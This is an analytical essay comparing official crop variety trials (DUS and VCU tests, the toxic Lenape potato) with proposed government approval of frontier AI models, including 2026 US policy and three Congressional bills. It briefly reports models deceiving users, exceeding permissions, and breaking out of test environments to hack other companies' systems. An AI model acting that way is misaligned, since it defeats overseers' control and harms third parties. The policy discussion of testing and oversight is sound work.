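# Crop variety release testing as a model for staged approval of AI models

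## How a new crop variety and a new AI model reach the market

Under crop variety release testing, a government allows a new type of wheat, maize or potato onto the market only after official trials. A variety is a named type of a crop, such as a particular winter wheat, whose seed gives the same kind of plant each time a farmer sows it. In the European Union, Britain and many countries of Africa and Asia, nobody may sell seed of a new farm-crop variety until a public authority has listed it, which means entering it on an official register. The trials before listing usually take two or three growing seasons, and the authority can later remove a variety from the register.

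AI has no such system. Companies decide when to release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), and as of December 2026 the US government took part in that decision only with their consent. Three proposals in Congress would change this, and one comes close to the rule seed law has applied for decades, which bars release without approval. Seed authorities have run compulsory trials on thousands of varieties since the middle of the last century, so anyone designing an approval system for AI has a long record to study.

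### A winter wheat, from first cross to farm

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn and harvest it the following summer, so a single trial takes most of a year and nobody can speed it up. A breeder starts a new variety by choosing two parents that make up for each other's faults, such as a high-yielding wheat with weak straw and a sturdier one that resists yellow rust, a fungal disease. Wheat normally fertilises itself, so the breeder has to remove the pollen-bearing anthers from one parent's flowers and dust on pollen from the other.

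The first generation of offspring is uniform. In the second, the parents' genes reshuffle and nearly every plant differs from its neighbour. The breeder picks the promising plants, sows their seed and repeats the process. Each round of self-fertilisation brings the lines closer to breeding true, which takes five or six generations. A laboratory method called doubled haploidy produces a true-breeding line in one step, in which technicians raise plants with only one set of chromosomes and then double it. Either way, the breeder still has to grow the remaining lines in field plots for several years to see which yield well. A large programme makes hundreds of crosses a year and enters a handful of lines for official testing. Six to eight years usually pass between the cross and the application.

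Applicants in Britain send the Animal and Plant Health Agency a fee, a description of the variety and a seed sample. The authority keeps seed as the reference that defines the variety. Most breeders apply at the same time for plant breeders' rights, a form of intellectual property that lets them collect royalties on seed sales.

Two sets of tests then run at the same time. The DUS test checks whether the variety is distinct from known ones, uniform from plant to plant and stable over generations. The VCU (value for cultivation and use) test checks whether it performs well enough compared with listed varieties to be listed itself. Both take two years in Britain. In Germany, where the Federal Plant Variety Office (Bundessortenamt) runs the procedure, the DUS test also normally takes two years, but VCU trials for winter wheat take three. If the results are good enough, the authority lists the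 variety and it can legally be sold.

Few British farmers buy on the strength of listing alone. The Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board, which farmers fund through a levy, publishes a Recommended List, a voluntary guide to which listed varieties growers should choose. It takes its candidates from the wheats that did best in the official trials, grows them for one more harvest and publishes the new list around the end of the year. The German states run regional trials that serve much the same purpose. For a breeder who applied in the late summer of 2026, the calendar would look roughly like this:

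| Step | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| First cross | about 2019 | about 2019 |
| Application | late summer 2026 | late summer 2026 |
| Harvests of the official trials | 2027 and 2028 | 2027, 2028 and 2029 |
| Listing | first half of 2029 | early 2030 |
| Further trials to advise growers | harvest of 2029 | from the harvest of 2030 |
| Seed widely on sale | autumn 2030 | autumn 2030 |

A new variety reaches farmers in the same autumn in Germany and Britain, because German law requires a third official season of trials and British buyers wait for one even though their law does not require it. It takes about eleven years to get from the initial cross to sowing on farms, and the official part accounts for roughly four of them.

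The time needed to multiply seed also limits how quickly a new variety can reach the market. A hectare of wheat takes around 180 kilograms of seed and yields about eight tonnes, so a stock can grow about fortyfold in a year. A breeder who starts with 100 kilograms has four tonnes after one harvest, 160 after two and 6,400 after three, before losses in cleaning. Those 6,400 tonnes would sow some 35,000 hectares, about two per cent of Britain's wheat area. Breeders therefore multiply seed while the trials are still running, at their own risk, and sell the grain for feed if the variety fails.

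### Why states took charge of seed

Good and bad wheat varieties have grains that look much alike, so a buyer learns the difference at harvest, after paying for the seed and using up the season. Even then, the buyer can't easily tell whether a poor crop came from the seed, the weather or the field. A merchant who knows this has little reason to be careful with names. In the early twentieth century, merchants sold one variety under several names and several varieties under one name, and official stations spent years sorting out the synonyms.

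Britain first tried labels. The Seeds Act of 1920 required sellers to declare such things as purity and germination, the share of seeds that sprout. These labels helped farmers avoid dead or dirty seed but gave no information about yield. The National Institute of Agricultural Botany, founded in Cambridge in 1919, filled that gap with trials, and in 1944 it published its first recommended list of wheats. The list was advisory, so farmers could ignore it.

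Continental governments went further. France opened an official catalogue of varieties in 1932, and a German decree of 1934 put the seed trade under state control as part of the Nazi drive for self-sufficiency in food. After the war, food shortages gave democracies their own reason to control seed. Better seed raises output without more land or labour, and ministries that were paying farmers to produce wanted them to sow productive varieties. France barred the sale of varieties outside its catalogue in 1949. West Germany passed its seed law in 1953 and set up the federal office that still runs the tests. The lists also made it easier for breeders to collect royalties, because they fixed which variety each name referred to.

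The European Economic Community made these national practices law across its member states. A 1966 directive covered the marketing of cereal seed, and a 1970 directive required every member state to keep a catalogue of accepted varieties and to admit new varieties of farm crops only after both kinds of test. Once one state had listed a variety, it entered a common catalogue and could, with some exceptions, be sold in every member state. The United Kingdom joined in 1973 and introduced its compulsory National List the same year, nearly three decades after the voluntary one. It kept the system when it left the European Union, and since 2021 it has had one list for Great Britain and another for Northern Ireland.

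The United States never adopted this approach. Its Federal Seed Act of 1939 regulates the accuracy of seed labels but lets buyers choose the variety, and they can consult trial results that state universities publish.

Newly independent countries could draw on both patterns, and their ministries often had an adviser from a country that used one of them. Kenya's Seeds and Plant Varieties Act of 1972 follows Britain's Plant Varieties and Seeds Act of 1964, even in its title, and Kenya later required national performance trials before release. Former French colonies in West Africa drew up catalogues modelled on the French one. India, where the Rockefeller Foundation and American agricultural universities were active, mixed the two patterns. Its Seeds Act of 1966 sets minimum standards for seed of varieties that the government has notified but leaves certification voluntary, while a national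 network of coordinated trials decides which public varieties to release. Many ministries copied the rules of rich countries without having the hundreds of trial plots and large staffs of inspectors that those countries had.

### How a frontier model reaches its users

A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains a model over some months and then tests it. Its staff measure what the model can do, especially dangerous skills such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also look for bad conduct, such as deceiving users or exceeding the permissions they gave. Outside specialists may get access for a short time. The company then compares the results with thresholds in a safety policy it wrote itself, adds safeguards where the policy calls for them, and decides whether to release the model. On the day of release it usually publishes the test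 results in a long document called a system card or model card. All this takes weeks or a few months, and the company can keep changing the model afterwards.

The developer therefore does the work of the breeder, the trial station and the listing authority. Seed firms also test their own lines, and for longer than the state does, but a listing depends on trials under official rules and on a decision that the firm does not make.

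The US government tests some models before release through a body in the Commerce Department. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though commentators still often call it CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. Its staff focus on national security risks and report their findings to the developer, which does not need a certificate from the center to release the model.

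In the autumn of 2026 this body also moved closer to the president's staff. The administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information, relayed by Reuters in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By then, two White House officials had been helping to manage the centre for six months at the commerce secretary's invitation. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office.

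President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review window in which developers can give national security agencies access to their most cyber-capable models before release. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change in attitude behind the order to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyber operations. Until then, the administration had mostly dismissed worries about AI and national security.

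Thirty days is less than a twentieth of the time a wheat variety spends in British official trials, from the first sowing to the second harvest. The comparison is a little unfair, since a tester can run a model thousands of times in an afternoon and wheat grows only once a year. The difference in openness is harder to explain. Anyone in Britain can look up the official procedures for wheat trials, but the administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August 2026 and had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

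### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton, who oversees the spy agencies, now also leads the government's dealings with the AI laboratories on safety. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the force's members.

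The Force works from an accord that six companies signed with the White House in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the Force and the companies agreed on the dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, took from the White House's own statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to:

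- form an internal team to monitor model safety,
- hire an external auditor,
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It is also to "aim" to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

These are promises with deadlines, and the Force has no licensing power to back them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news outlet Semafor, which called the accord nonbinding, and Stan also describes the pledges as voluntary. The commitments don't include a test that a model could fail. A company meets the December deadline by hiring an auditor, and Stan points out that they set no date by which the auditor must finish. The deadlines also aren't tied to model releases, so a company could release a new model in January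 when its auditor has barely started.

In practice the government may have more say than these documents suggest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer Weekly, remark in passing that mandatory approval would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They give no example, and the June order grants no such power. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill might well hold back a model if officials asked. A seed firm that fails to get its wheat listed receives a formal decision, with reasons, that it can contest, but neither a developer who yields to a private request nor the public receives one.

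### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three federal proposals that would replace consent with legal requirements. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, including the transparency laws that some states have already passed. They differ on the remaining points.

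| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Condition for release | Government approval | Government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
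| Who can stop a model | The government, by refusing approval | The commerce secretary | The government |

An independent verification organization is a licensed private body that tests models in place of the government.

The MONITOR Act is the closest to a seed list, because a developer would need approval for each advanced model before releasing it, just as a breeder needs a listing before selling seed. Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December 2026 as part of what a news release carried by Targeted News Service calls a major AI safety package. Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the developer, since the model stays off the market by default. Under a power to block, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, a model is released unless an official acts in time, and without binding standards the official has to argue from scratch that this particular model is dangerous.

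The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of a company's internal work than seed law does. A breeder may sow an unlisted, conventionally bred wheat on its own land without permission. The Act would have government evaluators test a model before the developer uses it internally, as well as before release, because a model can do harm from inside the laboratory. Jacobs cites models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Developers would be liable to third parties for the unintended actions of their models.

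One part of the draft has no parallel in seed law, where authorities judge each variety as it arrives and none limits how fast breeders raise yields. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision under which CAISI could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. They read this as letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

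The FRONTIER Act has the longest history of the three. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The draft came out in the same week as the June order, and Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* covered the two together. Bullock judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would have overridden state AI laws. The core of the draft became a bill within seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary. That version, H.R. 9925 of 23 July, sorted developers into tiers by size and called for model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according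 to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws. Obernolte is not sponsoring it for now, though Trahan says the two are still talking. That leaves the SAFE AI Act as the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah.

Hashim and colleagues give a timetable only for the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months, which they call the bill's biggest problem. That is short by the standards of seed testing, since a wheat variety that entered trials the day the act was signed would not yet have finished them. But frontier developers release new models several times a year, so several generations would reach the public before the first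 compulsory test.

All of this assumes that Congress passes a bill. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had released only an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft by early December, and Beyer was still asking experts for comments. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control.

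## What is approved, and what it must show

Under any of the three bills, officials would have to decide what they are approving and what the applicant must prove. A regulator can ask whether a product is what its name claims (identity), whether it is better than the products already on sale (merit), and whether it is safe. A product can do well on one of these and badly on another. Seed law has a test for identity, the DUS test, and a test for merit, the VCU test, but no general test for safety.

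### Identity: the DUS test

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2002/53/EC* (2002), the law on the common catalogue of farm-crop varieties, defines distinctness, uniformity and stability for the EU. A variety is distinct if it differs clearly, in at least one important characteristic, from every other variety known in the EU, including those still awaiting a decision. It is uniform if its plants, apart from a very few aberrations, are alike in the characteristics the examiners look at. It is stable if it still fits its description after repeated propagation. The uniformity standard allows for the way a crop reproduces. Rye plants, unlike wheat plants, fertilise one another, so a rye variety is always more mixed than a wheat variety.

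Examiners grow the candidate in field plots and record its characteristics, which for wheat include when the ears emerge, the height of the plant, the waxy bloom on the leaves and the shape of the ear. The Community Plant Variety Office, the EU's agency for breeders' rights, publishes a protocol for each major crop. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2003/90/EC* (2003) requires examiners to use every characteristic in the protocol that the weather and the plant allow them to observe. Many of these characteristics don't matter to a farmer. A waxy leaf doesn't make better bread, but it helps an examiner tell one wheat variety from another.

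To judge whether a candidate is distinct, the office compares it with known varieties, whose seed and descriptions it keeps in a reference collection. Growing all of them beside each candidate would take too much land, so examiners first sort varieties by a few "grouping" characteristics and leave out of the trial those that obviously differ from the candidate.

Examiners assess uniformity by counting off-types, which are plants that don't match the rest of the variety. The international guideline for wheat allows up to five in a sample of 2,000. If one plant in 1,000 of a variety is an off-type, a sample of that size will contain two on average and more than five only about 2 per cent of the time, so a variety that meets the one-in-a-thousand standard will rarely fail by chance. Examiners seldom test stability separately, because a variety that has proved uniform is usually stable too.

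Some of the scoring depends on the examiner's judgement. *Assessing the Opportunities and Risks of DUS and VCU Variety Testing* (Mendler-Drienyovszki, Magyar-Tábori and colleagues, 2024) reports the views of testing experts in 14 European countries and three others. The experts found some maize characters, such as silk colour, hard to score, and said that in these cases examiners rely on experience and on reference varieties that show each grade. Most testing offices favoured adding DNA markers, but respondents wanted governments to pay for them.

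The seed a breeder submits becomes the standard for all seed later sold under that variety's name. In Seed World's *Why Variety Verification Testing is Fundamental to Canada's International Seed Trade*, Mike Scheffel of the Canadian Seed Growers' Association describes how Canada checks later seed against that standard. Each year the Canadian Food Inspection Agency receives more than 2,000 seed samples, sows them on a farm in Ottawa next to the legal reference sample of each variety, and looks for plants that differ. Most samples come from the first generations after the breeder's own seed, so staff can catch a mix-up before growers multiply it. A DNA test on a few seeds can confirm that a sample is the right variety, but checking its purity would require testing several thousand seeds from each lot, whereas a field inspector looks at some 60,000 plants.

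If examiners can't tell a candidate apart from an existing variety, the directive also normally requires it to carry the existing name. This ends the use of several names for one variety, which was a widespread problem in the seed trade a century ago.

An identity test can be used without a test of merit. The British government uses the same identity test for plant breeders' rights as for the variety lists, according to its guidance, *DUS protocols for testing plant varieties*. Britain can test over 800 ornamental species this way, and the government does not assess whether a new rose is better than existing ones.

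### Merit: the VCU test

Farm crops must also be worth growing. In Germany, according to the Bundessortenamt's *National Listing*, a variety passes if examiners, weighing all its traits together, find it a "clear improvement" on similar varieties already on the list. The wording follows the EU directive, under which an improvement in one region is enough and examiners may disregard a weak trait if the variety is superior in others. For example, a wheat that yields slightly less than its rivals can still be listed if it resists a disease that they don't.

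The Commission's 2003 directive requires the examination to cover yield, resistance to harmful organisms, behaviour in the physical environment, and quality. For wheat, the physical environment includes frost and the wind and rain that flatten weak straw, and quality includes protein content and baking performance. The Bundessortenamt generally runs its trials without fungicides or growth regulators, the chemicals that keep straw short, because spraying would hide differences in resistance between varieties. Breeders apply to list about 900 farm-crop varieties a year in Germany, and the office's committees admit around a fifth of them.

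An authority can't judge improvement from a variety's yield alone, because weather affects every yield in the trial. Each trial therefore includes check varieties, which are established varieties grown in the same field under the same treatment. For example, in *Potato Variety Trials, 1968-1970*, Gauss and Brown (1971) used Katahdin and Superior as checks at a site in Ohio. One of the new varieties they grew was Lenape, which was bred for making chips.

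| Variety | Yield 1968 (tonnes per hectare) | Yield 1969 (tonnes per hectare) | Solids 1968 (%) | Chip colour 1968 (below 7 is acceptable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenape | 70 | 21 | 22.4 | 6.5 |
| Katahdin (check) | 61 | 26 | 17.7 | 6.9 |
| Superior (check) | 48 | 18 | 16.9 | 6.5 |

Lenape lost more than two-thirds of its yield between 1968 and 1969, but both checks lost more than half, probably because of heavy rain in July 1969. Without the checks, the drop would have looked like a failure of the variety. The result also depends on which check is used. Lenape beat Superior in both years, but it yielded 16 per cent more than Katahdin in 1968 and 17 per cent less in 1969. Authorities usually grow several checks for this reason, and they replace them as better varieties become available, so the standard for "clear improvement" keeps rising. Gauss and Brown ranked Lenape first among the eleven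 varieties they had grown for at least two seasons.

The EU is replacing its separate seed directives with a single regulation, which the Commission proposed in 2023. The Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal on it in June 2026. The merit test becomes one of value for *sustainable* cultivation and use. It stays compulsory for farm crops other than turf grasses, and for potatoes and vines, according to EUbusiness' *EU reaches provisional deal on new rules for plant reproductive material* (2026). Under the Commission's proposal, examiners would also consider how efficiently a variety uses water and nutrients and how much pesticide it needs. The new rules will start to apply four years after they enter into force, so a wheat variety that enters trials now will face the current test.

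Campaigners for crop diversity have disagreed about the reform. Gura, writing in *Weniger Vielfalt* (2026) before the final negotiations, expected the draft to reduce diversity and burden farmers with paperwork. Arche Noah, an Austrian group that conserves old varieties, was more pleased with the result. In a press release of 7 December 2026 (APA-OTS, *Brüssel*, 2026), it said that member states were agreeing on the law that day and that sellers would be able to sell diverse varieties without limits, though it still objected to new paperwork and to restrictions on farmers' right to seed. The longer list of traits will make "clear improvement" harder for examiners to judge, since a variety that needs less water may also yield less.

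### The Lenape potato

The Ohio ranking covered yield, solids and chip colour. It did not cover glycoalkaloids, natural toxins such as solanine that protect the plant from pests. All potatoes contain them, and Lenape contained several times the usual amount.

The US Department of Agriculture, Pennsylvania State University and the Wise Potato Chip Company bred Lenape partly from a wild potato known for its resistance to insects, and released it in 1967. Akeley, Mills and Cunningham (1968), in *Lenape*, introduced it to other breeders as high in solids and good for chipping. Canada registered it on 10 April 1969, according to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Registered Variety* entry for Lenape, so a government register did not keep it out. Some of the first people to eat it, mostly breeders and others in the trade, developed severe nausea, according to Koerth-Baker (2013), in *The case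 of the poison potato*. The Department and the Pennsylvania experiment station withdrew it on 11 February 1970.

The best measurements came afterwards, in Sinden and Webb's *Effect of variety and location on the glycoalkaloid content of potatoes* (1972), which compared Lenape with five commercial varieties at 39 places in 28 states. In 1970 Lenape averaged 29.3 milligrams of glycoalkaloids per 100 grams of potato, against 4.3 to 9.7 for the others, and in 1971 it averaged 28.1. Growing conditions also affected the levels, but Lenape's nearly identical averages in the two years point to the variety itself. Regulators recommend a limit of 20 milligrams per 100 grams, according to *Edible Tubers as a Source of Bioactive Compounds in Baked Goods*, and symptoms can begin at about one milligram per kilogram of body weight. A 60-kilogram adult would reach that dose with about 200 grams of Lenape,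 a single large potato, but would need some 760 grams of Katahdin.

It is unclear whether the breeders measured the toxin before release. Their published case for the variety rested on its solids content and chip quality, and trials like Ohio's gave it top marks on the traits they scored. The toxin would probably have helped Lenape in a modern VCU test, because it made the plant resistant to pests, which counts in a variety's favor. The four trait groups in the EU's directive don't include toxicity. A national office can measure glycoalkaloids as part of quality, but the directive doesn't require this. The rule that strong traits may make up for a weak one is also unsuited to poisons, since a good yield doesn't make a toxic potato safe to eat.

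Sweden had a similar case with Magnum Bonum, its third most widely grown potato in the early 1980s. In 1986 tests found high toxin levels in several commercial lots, a few consumers needed medical care, and the variety later went off sale, according to *Metabolomic and transcriptomic analyses identify external conditions and key genes*. These are two cases among thousands of potato varieties, and a cheap chemical test could have prevented both. The United States now has a recommended toxin limit for new potato varieties, though Koerth-Baker notes that nobody strictly enforces it.

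### Approving a trait instead of a variety

Genetically engineered crops do face a safety review before sale, but regulators approve an "event" rather than a variety. An event is one insertion of particular DNA at a particular place in a plant's genome. The company makes the insertion once, and breeders then cross it into many varieties suited to different soils and climates. MON 810, an insect-resistant maize that Monsanto developed, is one such event. In the EU, each maize variety that carries it still has to pass DUS and VCU tests, but its breeder doesn't have to prove again that the inserted gene is safe.

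Reviewers look for problems like Lenape's. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) describes the international guidelines, under which developers report on the toxicity of any new substance in the plant and compare its composition with that of the unmodified crop. Many countries apply this review only to crops made with particular engineering techniques. They do not require it for conventionally bred crops with similar traits, and Lenape was conventionally bred.

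The entomologist Fred Gould argues, as Koerth-Baker reports, that conventional breeding can carry more risk than genetic engineering, because a cross with a wild potato brings in a whole chromosome rather than one gene. This is a good reason to doubt that the breeding method shows how dangerous a variety is. But it doesn't mean most conventional varieties are dangerous, since breeders discard many bad lines long before release.

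In June 2026 the EU moved partway from judging plants by the method used to make them to judging the plants themselves. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) sets out the rules for newer techniques such as gene editing. A plant whose few changes could have come from conventional breeding will count as conventional once the authorities have verified this. Plants with more extensive changes will need a risk assessment and an authorisation. Developers can't use the easier route for plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, however small the change. AI law can likewise cover models by how developers make them, for example by the computing power used in training, or by what the models can do.

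### What an AI listing would cover

Users of a frontier model interact with a combination of weights, a system prompt and tools. The weights are the billions of numbers learned in training, and they determine how the model responds. The developer can alter them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The developer also writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, and connects the model to tools such as a web browser. Any of these can change within a day, and customers who build on the model can change some of them too.

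*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), a Harvard study of whether the American system of drug approval would suit AI, treats identifying the product as a central difficulty. The study defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test a product before release and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve it. This requires an identifiable product, which for drugs is the molecule. Anyone along the distribution chain can modify an AI model in ways that change its risks, so it is hard to say when a modified version is a new product that needs a new approval. A newly trained model that closely resembles an old one might not count as new.

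They add that a clear definition also matters after approval. A drug regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If an AI model misbehaves, its regulator has to know which other versions the finding applies to, which gets harder as the number of versions grows.

The DUS test suggests a reply. A wheat variety isn't a fixed object like a molecule either, because its plants can mutate and cross, and its seed can get mixed with other seed in a barn. Seed law makes the variety identifiable through a written description, a reference sample and a tolerance for off-types. Carpenter and Ezell accept that law partly creates the unit of approval in medicine too, and they don't claim that approval is impossible for AI.

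The developer could deposit with the regulator either a copy of the model's weights or a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that changes if any digit of the file changes. The entry would also record the system prompt, tools and safeguards used in testing. An inspector could then compare the registered hash with that of the model running on the company's servers, which would take much less work than growing 2,000 plots in Ottawa.

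Identifying a model only by a hash of its weights would be too strict, because even harmless compression to save money would change the hash. The registry would also need rules for derived versions. Under seed law, an altered variety that examiners can tell apart from the original has to pass all the tests itself. Breeders kept using Lenape as a parent after 1970, and its offspring Atlantic, now a widely grown chipping potato, is a separate variety. The 1991 convention on plant breeders' rights defines "essentially derived" varieties, but the category only determines whether the original's breeder must consent to their sale.

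AI law already has one rule for derived versions. The European Commission suggested in its July 2025 guidelines that a company that modifies a general-purpose model be treated as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. This threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computing power used for a change rather than the change's effect on the model. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, using a tiny fraction of the original training's computing power.

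A rule closer to DUS would compare behaviour. The regulator would choose characteristics that bear on risk, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how well it breaks into test systems. Testers would compare the altered version with the registered copy on these characteristics, and if the differences stayed within a tolerance fixed in advance, the approval would also cover the altered version. Because the tests would take only hours, a developer could repeat them at every update.

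Wheat examiners chose characters that the environment hardly affects, but a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and tools. German VCU trials leave out fungicides so that the variety alone determines the result, and separate laws cover what farmers spray. An AI regulator can't separate a model from its tools as easily, because a new tool may be what makes the model dangerous. It could test each model with the strongest tools available and let the approval cover anything weaker. If a developer publishes a model's weights, no inspector can check what users do with their copies, so the testers would have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards.

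A registry of this kind would do much to establish which version of a model is which, at least for models that stay on company servers. It would do less about another of Carpenter and Ezell's complaints, that there is no clear measure of how risky an AI system is, because identifying a model, like identifying a potato variety, doesn't show that it is safe.

### Check varieties and control groups

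Measuring risk also requires a comparison. If a chatbot answers a dangerous question correctly, the harm it adds depends on what the user could have done without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test of this in a real laboratory, with 153 novices randomly assigned either to a group that could use mid-2025 AI models or to a control group that had only the internet. Random assignment serves the same purpose as the shared field in a variety trial, because differences between people affect both groups about equally.

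The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks, chosen because they resemble steps in producing a virus. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the control group completed them all. The AI group did somewhat better on four of five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. In growing cells, for example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the control group. Only four or five people in each group completed the core set, so even a doubling of the success rate could have gone undetected. The result is reassuring about those models, but like a yield figure it applies only to the versions tested, and developers have released several generations since.

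Lenape's check varieties were potatoes already on sale, whereas Hong and colleagues' control group had no AI. Giving the control group last year's model would be a closer equivalent. A developer might prefer that and reason that a new model is acceptable if it adds little to the danger of those already available.

Seed authorities want a moving standard for merit because it makes each generation of varieties beat the last. For safety, a moving standard can let risk build up. Suppose a regulator lets each new model raise the success rate on some dangerous task by 5 per cent over the previous model's rate. After ten such releases the rate would be 63 per cent higher, though every model would have passed. A fixed baseline, such as the success rate of people working without AI, prevents this. Potato researchers have something similar for toxins called glycoalkaloids. The National Plant Germplasm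 System, the American seed bank, keeps Lenape as the standard variety for high glycoalkaloid content.

### Better, or only safe

Christian Schröder, speaking for German seed producers at a Bundestag hearing in 2005, defended the merit test as the driver of progress in breeding. Under this test, varieties enter the market through objective testing rather than advertising, and only if they improve on existing ones. One can make the same case for a merit test for AI models, which developers advertise with benchmark scores they choose themselves.

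A stronger argument for requiring a new AI model to offer something existing ones don't is that it can harm people who never use it. A farmer who buys a poor wheat bears most of the loss, but the victims of a cyberattack didn't choose the model used in it. If a new model adds some danger and does nothing that existing models can't do, the public bears the added risk without any benefit. Drug regulators similarly accept side effects in a medicine that works but not in one that doesn't.

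However, buyers of AI need less help than buyers of seed. A company can try two models on its own work in an afternoon and switch, without waiting for a harvest. Officials would also struggle to say what a general-purpose model should be better at. VCU examiners have this trouble even with a single crop. Mendler-Drienyovszki and colleagues point out that the trials generally use conventional methods and so miss many traits that matter to organic farmers. People use the same AI model for law, medicine, programming and homework, so an official ranking would favour models that did well at whichever uses the testers thought of.

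A merit test could also make models more dangerous. A higher wheat yield harms nobody, but the skills that make an AI model better at programming also make it better at breaking into computers. A rule that admitted only improved models would therefore push developers towards the abilities that worry safety regulators. A less capable model that is cheaper or more predictable might fail such a test, although it would be the safer choice for many users.

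The case for a general merit test is therefore weak. The safety test should be a separate threshold that no other strength can offset, which is the kind of test Lenape needed. Benefit would still count only when a model adds a measurable risk that its developer can't remove. The developer should then have to show that the model does something worthwhile that safer models can't, and an existing model could serve as the check.

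## How many sites and seasons are enough

A merit or safety threshold is useful only if the test can show which side of it a product falls on. Short field trials do this badly. A wheat that beats the check variety by 0.3 tonnes per hectare in one summer may be the better variety, or that summer may have suited it. Trial offices therefore grow each candidate at many sites over several seasons, and statisticians have worked out how much each extra site or season improves the test.

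### Why a second season

Comparing new varieties with check varieties corrects for weather that affects a whole field alike, but not for weather that affects some varieties more than others. A wet, windy July flattens a wheat with weak straw but leaves a sturdier one beside it standing. A bad year for yellow rust greatly reduces the yield of a susceptible variety and hardly affects a resistant one. Varieties also respond differently to soil and climate, so their ranking changes with place and season. Agronomists call this genotype-by-environment interaction.

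Hartung, Laidig and Piepho (2023), in *Effects of systematic data reduction on trend estimation from German registration trials*, analysed yields from 1,622 official winter wheat trials held between 1983 and 2016. The year, the place and their combinations accounted for about 81 per cent of the variation in yield, and lasting differences between varieties for only 7 per cent. Most of the 81 per cent cancels out when varieties are grown in the same field. The other 12 per cent, which comes from interactions and differences between plots, doesn't cancel out, and it is larger than the varieties' share.

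Suppose an office grows a variety at L sites in each of Y seasons. Leaving out the effects that all varieties share, the variance of its estimated mean yield is

$$V = \frac{s^2_{GY}}{Y} + \frac{s^2_{GL}}{L} + \frac{s^2_{e}}{LY}$$

Here $s^2_{GY}$ is the variety-by-season variance, which measures how much a variety's advantage shifts from one season to the next across the whole country. The variety-by-site variance, $s^2_{GL}$, measures how much it shifts from place to place. The residual variance, $s^2_{e}$, covers everything else, including chance differences between plots. The standard error of the difference between two varieties, which is the typical error in comparing them, is $\sqrt{2V}$. The variance is doubled because both averages are uncertain.

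Adding sites reduces the second and third terms but not the first, because every site in a given year has the same season. Talbot (1982), in *Variability of Herbage Varieties*, a thesis on British grass and clover trials, pointed out that the variety-by-season variance therefore limits how low V can go when the number of seasons is fixed.

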